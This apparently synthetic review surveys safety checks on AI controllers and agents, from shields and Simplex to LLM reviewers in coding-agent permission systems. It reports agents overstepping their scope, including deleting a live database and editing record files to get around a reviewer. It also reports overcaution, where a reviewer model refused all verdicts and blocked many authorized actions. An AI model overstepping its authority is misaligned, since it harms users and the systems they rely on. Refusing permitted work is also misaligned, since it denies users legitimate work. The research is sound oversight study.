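The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if necessary. Checking afterwards also works with a policy that has finished training. Either way, the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model. A cautious model can still cause unnecessary blocks. If people always drew at least half a litre a second from the tank, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, but the shield would forbid it because the model includes the possibility that nothing flows out.

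### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the safety property as long as the surroundings behave as the model describes. If a pressure surge that the model leaves out pushed 3 litres a second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow. The same would happen with a normal inflow if the gauge read 5 litres too low, because the shield would treat 98 litres as 93. The guarantee also requires that the valve obey the shield and that the system start in a state from which safety is possible.

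Even if all of this holds, the guarantee covers only what the engineers wrote down. The tank's safety property doesn't include temperature, so the water could be scalding without violating it.

The researchers tested shields in simulation, where these assumptions are easy to meet. In a submarine game, for example, the policy learned from images of the screen, but the shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. The shielded agents never broke their safety properties. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Shielding also made learning faster in most tests and did not reduce performance in any.

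A shield with a correct model leaves no gap for an agent to find, unlike the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained, but somebody has to supply the model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable.

Without an exact model, a system can try to learn the safe set. For a language-model agent, Pandya and colleagues define this set as the situations from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever, a definition similar to that of Alshiekh and colleagues. ReGuard, the reviewer Pandya and colleagues built, only approximates the set, so it provides no guarantee.

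### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers often use another design, the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over if necessary.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but verified. A third program, also verified, prevents the fast one from adding, changing or deleting items and checks that its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

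It is easy to check whether a list is in order, but there may be no way to check whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks something weaker, which is whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The states from which it can do so form the recoverable region, *R*. The switching condition is:

carry out the complex controller's command if the next state is certain to be in *R*; otherwise, switch to the simple controller

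A car approaching an obstacle at a steady 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the system checks ten times a second whether the simple controller must take over, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the controller has to take over by the time the obstacle is 42 metres away. If each check took four seconds, the time ReasonLight's language model takes at a traffic light, the controller would have to take over at 120 metres.

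*R* can be smaller than a shield's set *W*, because *R* depends on what one particular controller can do, while *W* allows for any sequence of actions. But to find *R*, engineers need to analyse only that controller. Yang, Islam and colleagues find *R* with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a system under the simple controller will never cross a certain boundary.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal controller runs new and complex software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha supports Simplex with such examples and logical argument, but not with an experiment measuring how many failures it prevents.

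The argument requires that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one acts in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) say in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't set a deadline for correcting a dangerous course. The question has become more pressing as engineers apply Simplex to robots and vehicles controlled by neural networks, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) do in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

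Simplex also suggests a reason to doubt that a second large model makes a good final check. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, summarises the article's conclusion that reliability depends on having a simple, reliable core, not on how much the components differ. A language model isn't a simple component, even though it differs from the neural network it reviews.

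### Checking a language model's plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar principle to language models. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and external checkers, called critics, test it. Hard critics are programs that test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each step is possible and the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the language model receives the reasons and tries again. The system returns only plans that every hard critic has accepted.

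The critics can block a bad plan, but they can't make the language model find a good one. In Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, the model and critics together solved 82% of puzzles within 15 rounds, whereas GPT-4 alone solved about a third. When the researchers renamed the objects and actions to disguise the puzzle, the success rate was only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plan that could pass.

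Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four kinds of scheduling problem, with up to ten rounds for each. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
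| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Critics helped in every case, but on the hardest, ten-city trips, GPT-4o still solved only 6 of 200. The test also favoured the critics, because the researchers used the benchmarks' own grading code. In most applications, someone would have to write that code and could get it wrong. GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that worked as well after small corrections, but it had a clear specification to work from.

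A formal check can be narrower than the goal. In the task of meeting friends, for example, the aim is to meet as many as possible, but the critic, as Gundawar and colleagues describe it, tests only whether each planned meeting is feasible. A plan to meet one friend and ignore nine others would therefore pass.

The claim that language models can't plan is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and specialised planning programs on 360 new planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialised program solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When every name in the problems was replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

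However, the argument for an external check holds even if language models are good at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the problems. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, the validator Kambhampati and colleagues had used, because a language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid.

Formal tools now improve some models' success more than others'. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system that combines language models with a formal planning language. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average success on a set of planning tasks from 77% to 92%. GPT-5.4 also improved greatly, reaching 100% on three of the four tasks. Gemini-3-flash gained almost nothing because it already solved about 97% without help.

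### Written rules for agents

LLM-Modulo checks a whole plan before anyone uses it, whereas AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) checks an agent's actions while the agent works. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever the agent is about to transfer money (the trigger), test whether the recipient is outside the user's family (the condition) and, if so, require the user's confirmation (the response). A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or make the language model reconsider.

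Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. Hand-written rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any dangerous task in ten categories, including one in which it had completed 79% of the tasks without rules. A single rule against pouring liquid onto anything not on an approved list covered 96 dangerous cases. With the rules, the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation.

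The coding test is harder to interpret. The researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The 58 programs in two of the categories turned out not to contain the flaw the rules were meant to detect, and without those categories the rules flagged 91%. People inspected the flagged programs and allowed about one in six as harmless. Because a person made the final decision on each flagged program, this setup could lead to approval fatigue in everyday use. The test also had no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

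Fixed rules are fast to check. Evaluating a rule's condition took less than three milliseconds on average, while the coding agent took about 25 seconds to run.

### Harms that are hard to write down

Critics of fixed rules reply that many harms depend on what the user meant. When a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, deleting one from a shared server may be what they wanted or far more than they meant. A rule based only on the command gives the same result in both cases, so it will either block wanted work or allow damage. Telling the cases apart would require information about what the user had authorised, which something would have to extract from ordinary language. Users can write down permissions in advance, but they can't foresee every case.

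Conditions that sound simple can also require judgement. Before a rule can check whether a payment to "Bob" is going to a family member, the system has to identify which Bob the user means.

When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules, some had gaps and others were too broad. A rule to protect critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. When asked to prevent harm from spilled liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. To prevent collisions, it made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance and allowed overtaking. The o1 rules still caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. A more careful author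 would avoid some of these mistakes but would still have to anticipate the same variety of situations.

Permissions can have gaps too. Auto mode's default instructions let an agent install software packages that a project already lists. Willison points out that this doesn't protect against an attacker tampering with one of those packages, as had happened with LiteLLM that morning. A fixed rule with the same wording would have the same gap. A sandbox can limit the damage even if the malicious package goes undetected, because it restricts what any program can reach.

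### Judgement within fixed limits

A language model can make the judgements that depend on meaning, within limits that fixed rules enforce. Supporters of fixed rules therefore don't need to claim that rules can express everything.

Shi designed a traffic controller that uses fixed rules as the final check. After the language model reviews a phase, a filter enforces the minimum and maximum green times, the yellow interval and pedestrian crossings. In Shi's example, the maximum is 45 seconds and the light has been green for 25. If the language model recommended another 30 seconds, the filter would cut the extension to 20. Shi reports no violations after filtering, but a correct filter would achieve that even if the language model answered at random. The result therefore supports using fixed limits but doesn't show whether the language model's advice is good.

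The driving system AutoAgent0 provides better evidence for combining a language model with fixed rules, because the car completed far more routes when the model worked within the rules than with the rules alone. The car still had some collisions, so fixed rules don't guarantee safety. They relied on an imperfect description of the road and couldn't predict with certainty what other road users would do.

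The order of the checks also matters, because a limit is final only if the reviewer cannot lift it. In Shi's design, the filter acts after the language model, and its decision is final. In Codex, Auto-review can approve requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, so a model makes the final decision on those requests.

How much fixed rules add depends on how many of the reviewer's misses they stop. The hypothetical reviewer with a 20% miss rate let through 4 of 20 bad actions. If the rules stopped half of those, only 2 would get through, but all 4 would if the rules stopped only blatant actions that the reviewer would have caught anyway. Coding agents may be closer to the second case. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, which is also the hardest thing to write into a rule.

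## Is judging an action easier than choosing one?

The four views differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how hard it is to judge an action. If judging an action is much easier than choosing one, a general language model can usefully review a controller it could not replace. If judging is about as hard, the model needs something extra, such as experience of the controller's past runs or a question narrow enough for a fixed rule to answer.

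The idea that judging is easier than choosing predates language models. Anyone can check a finished sudoku by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes, but solving it may take an hour. The P versus NP problem in computer science is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also points to the distinction in psychology between recognising something and recalling it.

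A finished sudoku contains everything needed to check it, but a single step of a controller doesn't. To judge whether a traffic light should change now, a reviewer has to estimate what the queues will do afterwards, which is most of the work of choosing. A reviewer that could do this perfectly could also run the lights:

*a*\* = the action with the highest *Q*(*x*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the expected result of taking action *a* in situation *x*. At an intersection with four signal phases, finding the best action, *a*\*, takes only four judgements. A robot arm has too many possible movements to score one by one, so even a perfect judge would need a policy to propose good candidates.

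### What a reviewer can check without predicting

Chess has both kinds of judgement. Whether a move is legal depends only on the game so far, but whether it wins a piece depends on the opponent's replies. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) presents a system for checking chess commentary. The system uses the rules to test claims that a move is available, and a chess engine that looks ahead to test claims that a move wins material.

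The actions that reviewers see in practice divide in a similar way:

| Like checking a sudoku | Requires a prediction |
|---|---|
| Is this green light longer than the legal maximum? | Will a longer green light shorten waits? |
| Does this command delete files outside the project folder? | Will this script break the live database? |
| Is each step of this plan possible under the stated rules? | Will the gripper hold the can? |

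Engineers can sometimes turn a prediction into a simple check by doing the predicting in advance, as they did for the water tank's shield.

### Judging a car on a hill

In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models understood trained controllers. They recorded about 2,000 steps from seven simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link chain called Acrobot, landing a spacecraft, and moving, pushing or sliding an object with a robot arm. The language models received a description of the task and the controller's recent states, actions and rewards, mostly as numbers. The models had to predict either the controller's next action or whether each number describing the state would rise, fall or stay the same.

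The researchers also gave the models an accept-or-reject test, which is closer to a reviewer's job. They showed each model the current state and a proposed action, encouraged it to look for flaws, and asked for a final vote of true or false. The proposal was sometimes the controller's real action and sometimes a different one. The published accuracy figures for this test cover only about 50 steps of the car task.

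In that task, the car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. Its engine can change its velocity by only 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car can't drive straight up. It has to rock back and forth to build momentum, so accelerating away from the flag is often correct. A reviewer that considers only the next step would reject some of the best actions.

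| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8b | Llama3-70b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an action, car | 67% | 52% | 65% | 81% |
| Predict the next action, car | 81% | 69% | 87% | – |
| Predict the next action, Acrobot | 46% | 45% | 65% | – |
| Predict the next action, pendulum | 17% | 4% | 12% | – |
| Predict the next state, car | 37% | 34% | 41% | – |
| Predict the next state, Acrobot | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |
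| Predict the next state, pendulum | 8% | 7% | 5% | – |

The prediction figures are averages over different lengths of history and leave out GPT-4o. On the car task, the other three models were all worse at judging an action than at predicting one, even though a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no judgment and only a third of the time when predicting one of three actions.

This is evidence against the idea that judging is easier, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. They used different steps, and a model can predict many actions correctly just by repeating the last one. With so few steps, GPT-4o's 81% could be off by about 11 points in either direction. The accuracy figures also don't separate misses from false blocks.

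The state predictions suggest why judging was hard. A prediction counted as correct only if the model got every number right. Acrobot has six numbers, each with three possible answers, so random guessing would succeed about once in 3⁶ = 729 attempts, or 0.14% of the time, and the models did little better. Lu and colleagues also read the models' explanations on the car task. Some models ignored minus signs and so treated −0.5 as closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is. Some described overshooting the flag as a risk, although the goal is to pass it. Llama3-8b misunderstood the task in 30 of the 50 steps, and GPT-4o in three.

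All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the study with newer ones. The closest recent measurement is in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a language model to predict how an agent's surroundings would respond to its actions. In cases where the model wrote down an explicit prediction before acting, training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one case, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing settings wouldn't be enough, because the server would reject unknown recipients before checking those settings.

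A mail server's behaviour is well documented in text, unlike the motion of a two-link chain, so the higher scores don't show that newer models have mastered physical control. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose between raw robot movements, it succeeded no more often than HDH, a small reviewer trained on the robot's own runs.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

A check that is easy for a program can be hard for a language model. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 examples of each. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, a player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The other two were the block-stacking puzzle Blocks World and its disguised version.

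In one version of the system, GPT-4 also checked its own answers, criticised those it rejected and tried again. In another, a program that is always right checked the answers instead. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds in both versions. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of GPT-4 as a checker, where "bad actions" are wrong answers.

| Puzzle | Solved, first answer | Solved, GPT-4 checks | Solved, program checks | GPT-4's miss rate | GPT-4's false-block rate |
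|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

A few lines of code can check a colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of every connection. GPT-4 nevertheless rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because it invented connections or misread colours. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, but rejecting every colouring in the same set would have scored 76.4%. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

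The program's feedback made little difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times without feedback and let the program pick out a correct answer, its success rates on the four puzzles were 28%, 40%, 68% and 9%. Most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one.

Stechly and colleagues argue that the classical reason to expect checking to be easier may not apply to language models. An exact procedure can take fewer steps to check an answer than to find one, but a model that works more like approximate recall doesn't follow such a procedure. Their Blocks World result is a partial exception, because GPT-4's checks did raise its score there. Exact checkers have kept their advantage with models newer than GPT-4. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) found that adding an external checker lets general language models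 close much of the gap with models trained specifically on chess.

### What newer studies of checking have found

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models on nine kinds of question. They measured how much a checker would help if the proposer kept answering until the checker accepted:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − *p*

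Here *p* is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct without a checker. With a miss rate *m* and a false-block rate *f*, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*]

The gain is positive only if the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones (1 − *f* > *m*). GPT-4 did not meet this condition on graph colouring, where it accepted 4.2% of the correct answers and 6.5% of the wrong ones.

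Gains were largest for sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. They were smaller for matrix multiplication, where checking has no comparable shortcut, and for factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as a solver. *The Future of Facts* disputes the conclusion about factual questions. It argues that one earlier study found no gap between checking and answering because it used facts the models already knew well. It also mentions research on other tasks in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

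The strongest reasoning models in the study by Lu, Teehan and colleagues gained almost nothing from rechecking their own answers. They may already do most of the checking while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% of those from two older model families.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models that solve problems better generally also check solutions better. The link was clearest for problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard ones, a stronger checker often added little. They also found that a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect than a weak model's. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the performance gap between the smaller and the larger one shrank by 75.7%. A reviewer may therefore become less useful as the model it reviews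 improves.

How the reviewer is asked to judge also matters. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had three models each produce eight answers to a problem. Another model compared the answers in pairs, considering one aspect at a time, such as logical soundness, and the winners advanced in a knockout tournament. This method beat approving or rejecting each answer separately, majority voting and a trained scoring model in 14 of 15 combinations of answering model and task. The tasks included finding legal chess moves and finding strong ones.

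For two of the three proposers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, the checker was a smaller or older model from the same company. These pairs make up ten of the 15 combinations, so in at least nine of them a weaker model's comparisons selected better answers than a majority vote among the stronger model's answers. This is good evidence that judging can be easier than choosing, even for capable proposers. It supports candidate selection more than a veto, because the better of two actions may still be unsafe.

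### Showing the reviewer the outcome: SEAL

Judging an action involves predicting its result and deciding whether that result is good. A language model may be poor at predicting the result but good at evaluating it. For example, it can infer little from a list of joint positions about how a robot will move, but it may recognise from a picture that the robot has picked up the wrong object.

SEAL, the system Wu and colleagues describe in *Do What You Say*, uses a simulator to predict the results of a robot policy's actions. It runs the policy's ten candidate movement sequences in parallel, each in its own copy of a simulated kitchen. As each sequence finishes, GPT-4o judges whether the result fulfils the policy's written plan, based on the plan, an image from the start of the task and images of the result. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

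The table compares SEAL with the same policy without a reviewer. The policy had trained on the largest of the study's three datasets.

| Tasks | Policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Familiar tasks, reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Familiar tasks, new camera position and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials of each of at least ten tasks, so these gains are too large to be chance. But they depend on the policy. After training on the smallest dataset, the policy completed 18% of new combinations alone and 16% with SEAL, presumably because the ten candidates rarely included a good one.

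The main limitation is that SEAL's predictions can't be wrong, because the robot was simulated and the same simulator supplied both the predictions and the results. After GPT-4o approved a sequence, the researchers continued from the state that sequence had reached. In effect, the robot could try ten times and keep the first attempt that looked successful. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether GPT-4o can judge outcomes, but it doesn't test the harder job of predicting them.

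An imperfect simulator could remove much of the benefit. Suppose that one candidate in ten would work, and that the simulator shows the wrong outcome for 10% of the candidates, good and bad alike. Even if GPT-4o judged every picture perfectly, the share of approved candidates that really work would be

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If half of the candidates would work, the same simulator would give 90%. So weak policies, which have the most to gain from a reviewer, also need the most accurate simulator.

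GPT-4o made mistakes too, especially when something blocked the camera's view or when it had to judge whether the gripper was holding an object. Each answer took 7 to 10 seconds, but running the checks in the background kept the average time per robot step to about a third of a second.

### Learning to predict: FOREWARN

A real robot can't try several movements and undo the ones it doesn't want, so FOREWARN, an earlier system that Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built in *From Foresight to Forethought*, learns to predict outcomes instead. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a series of actions. The researchers trained it separately for each task on about 300 recordings of a real robot arm, including failed attempts.

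FOREWARN samples 100 movement plans from the policy and groups them into six candidates. The world model predicts the result of each candidate as a compressed code rather than a picture. A vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, trained to read these codes, describes each result in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". It then picks the description that best fits the user's instruction.

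The researchers tested FOREWARN on picking up a cup, picking up a bag of chips and moving a fork into a bowl. They then changed the instructions so that each task had to be done a different way. For example, they told the robot that oil covered the cup's handle, so it should grasp the rim instead. The table gives success rates for the cup, the bag and the fork, with 20 trials each.

| What chose the movement | Original instructions | New instructions |
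|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| Language model given raw actions | 40%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| World model with a success-or-failure classifier | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |

The language model that read raw actions hardly helped, even though it had trained on the same recordings. It described the outcome correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 82% for FOREWARN, so its main problem was prediction. The simple classifier did as well as FOREWARN until the instructions changed, and then it kept choosing actions that fit the old instructions. In FOREWARN, the language model therefore interpreted what the user now wanted, while the world model supplied the physical knowledge. Although twenty trials is a small sample, these differences are large.

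Pictures of the outcome were not enough on their own for GPT-4o to describe the robot's movement reliably. It was correct 52% of the time with real images of what the robot went on to do, and only 35% of the time with the world model's predicted images. It often misidentified the part of the object the gripper was touching. SEAL gave GPT-4o the easier task of judging whether the right object had ended up in the right place.

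Wu, Tian and colleagues attribute most of FOREWARN's remaining failures to imprecise predictions by the world model. Their description test suggests a smaller effect, since replacing the predictions with the actual outcomes raised accuracy only from 82% to 85%. FOREWARN also takes 3.7 seconds per decision, which is too slow to correct a grip that has started to slip.

### An experiment that would settle it for one task

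Someone deciding whether to add a reviewer to a particular controller could test the question directly. They would save a set of typical situations in a simulator, or in a software environment that they can reset, and run every candidate action to the end several times to find out which ones really work. They would then compare the following arrangements on the same situations:

- the policy acts alone
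- the language model chooses an action alone
- the language model reviews the policy's proposals
- the language model reviews the proposals and also sees their predicted outcomes
- the language model reviews the proposals and also sees their true outcomes

The language model should have the same information about the situation and the same time to reason whether it is judging an action or choosing one. If the reviewer picks among several candidate actions, the test also needs a version that picks at random.

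| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Policy and reviewer together beat both the policy alone and the language model alone | The language model is more useful as a judge than as a controller |
| The language model alone does as well as the pair | It may as well choose the actions |
| Review helps only when the model sees true outcomes | Prediction is the obstacle, and a better simulator or world model could help |
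| Review doesn't help even with true outcomes | The model can't recognise a good result, or the policy offers too few good actions |

The recorded outcomes show how often at least one candidate worked, so they would distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. The Hong Kong test of ReasonLight is fairly close to this design. It compared the policy alone, a vision-language model alone, and the policy with a reviewer. But the reviewer wasn't given the true outcomes, so the test can't separate poor prediction from poor judgement.

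The test also has to be large enough. Each arrangement would need about 900 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success from 80% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level.

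## Does the reviewer know what is allowed?

Even a reviewer with perfect judgement needs to know what is allowed. Suppose a user, Alex, asks a coding agent to delete the old files for a range of support tickets, and the same storage area contains old files belonging to a colleague, Sam. The agent proposes deleting all of them. The reviewer needs to know who owns each file, which is a fact a program can look up. It also needs to know whether Alex meant everyone's files or only Alex's own. That is a rule about what Alex permits, and it may not be written down anywhere if Alex left it out of the request.

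A reviewer can find a missing fact by querying the system or reading more of the agent's work, but it can't learn what the user has allowed by looking at the files. The authorization scope is the set of things the user has permitted the agent to change, and an action on anything else is out of scope.

Agents tend to guess when the scope is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. Nothing in the instructions had enforced the limit to the test environment. The researchers wrote 2,208 versions of 69 routine operations tasks, many of them vague, and ran coding agents on them without approval prompts. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than it should have.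 Hints that the action would affect a shared or live system barely made the agents less willing to act.

### Auto mode and vague requests

Ji and colleagues had earlier built AmPermBench, the test in which 81% of unsafe actions got past Claude Code's auto mode. It contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or delete old stored files. Some requests name a single object, while others are as loose as "delete the stale artifacts for ticket range 48xx". Most tell the agent that if it can find enough information, it should act without asking. A reference answer lists the objects that the agent may change.

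For that loose request, the reference answer permits deleting only Alex's files from a software project called auth, although the request mentions neither Alex nor auth. In one run, auto mode allowed the deletion, and the agent recorded deleting five files. Three were permitted by the reference answer, one was Alex's but came from another project, and one was Sam's.

Across all the requests, the agent proposed 253 changes:

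| | Unsafe changes allowed | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Changes the reviewer saw | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The other 93 changes never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without review. In this test, some of those files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the proper deletion command, it often edited the record instead. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, and a better reviewer could not have stopped them. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can review them through version control, but that is less reassuring when a live system depends on the file.

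Among the changes it did see, the reviewer blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so it was no better than chance at separating the two. It seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. Auto mode blocked 9% of safe changes when the requests concerned test systems and 35% when they concerned live systems, while the miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%. The user had authorized 13 of the 14 service restarts it blocked.

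The 81% figure probably overstates the problem, though. A language model, Claude Opus, decided which changes were unsafe, and it sometimes objected to how the agent made a change rather than what it changed. In one case, the agent deleted exactly the file the user had named, but Opus still counted this as a miss because the agent had edited the record instead of using the storage command. A human who checked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44.

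Auto mode's overall benefit was small. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

### The same requests on three products

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. They dropped the model judge and took their labels from the reference answers. An action is out of scope if it affects any object that isn't on the list, whatever method the agent uses. Each product also ran 244 cases in which planted text tried to misdirect the agent, making 372 cases in total. All the out-of-scope actions came from the 128 ordinary requests, with these results:

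| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Codex's and Qwen Code's reviewers blocked a slightly larger share of the authorized actions than of the out-of-scope ones.

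These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. Claude Code's agent went out of scope only 24 times, so its reviewer's true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. When the researchers had the reviewer judge the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

The wording of the request strongly affected what the agents proposed. When the request named the object, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When it gave only a ticket range and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so for 31% of requests, and Codex for 75%. This casts doubt on the 94% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found in the original study for requests that named a single object, because many of those misses may have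 been objections to the agent's method.

### Stronger models and more context

A stronger model does not necessarily make a better reviewer. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded reviews, unchanged, to a stronger model from the same company. For Codex, it missed 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual reviewer. For Qwen Code, it missed 26 of 35, compared with 25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had one miss out of 24, compared with 10 for the usual reviewer, but its refusals account for the entire improvement. It refused to give a verdict in all 197 reviews that reached the second, reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action when the reviewer gives no verdict, so every refusal counted as a block. On 224 authorized actions from the planted-text cases, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

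The researchers also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under a common procedure. The share of out-of-scope actions missed ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

Giving the reviewers more information didn't reduce misses overall either. With only the request and the agent's commands, the nine models together missed 58% of out-of-scope actions. They missed 62% with the results of the agent's tools added, and 59% with each object's current owner and status added as well. The extra information cut false blocks from 25% to 16%, but its effect on misses varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

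This is because, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that determined whether the action was allowed appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For example, learning that a file belongs to Sam rules out deleting it only if Alex's request was limited to Alex's own files. Without that rule, a reviewer has to guess what the benchmark's reference answer permits, and a more capable model is not obviously better at guessing.

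A cautious reviewer could still block whatever the user hasn't clearly approved, which is roughly what Anthropic tells its reviewer to do. By that standard, many of the misses were mistakes even though the rule was missing. But a reviewer that applied the standard strictly would also have blocked many deletions that the reference answers allow.

### Stating the rule

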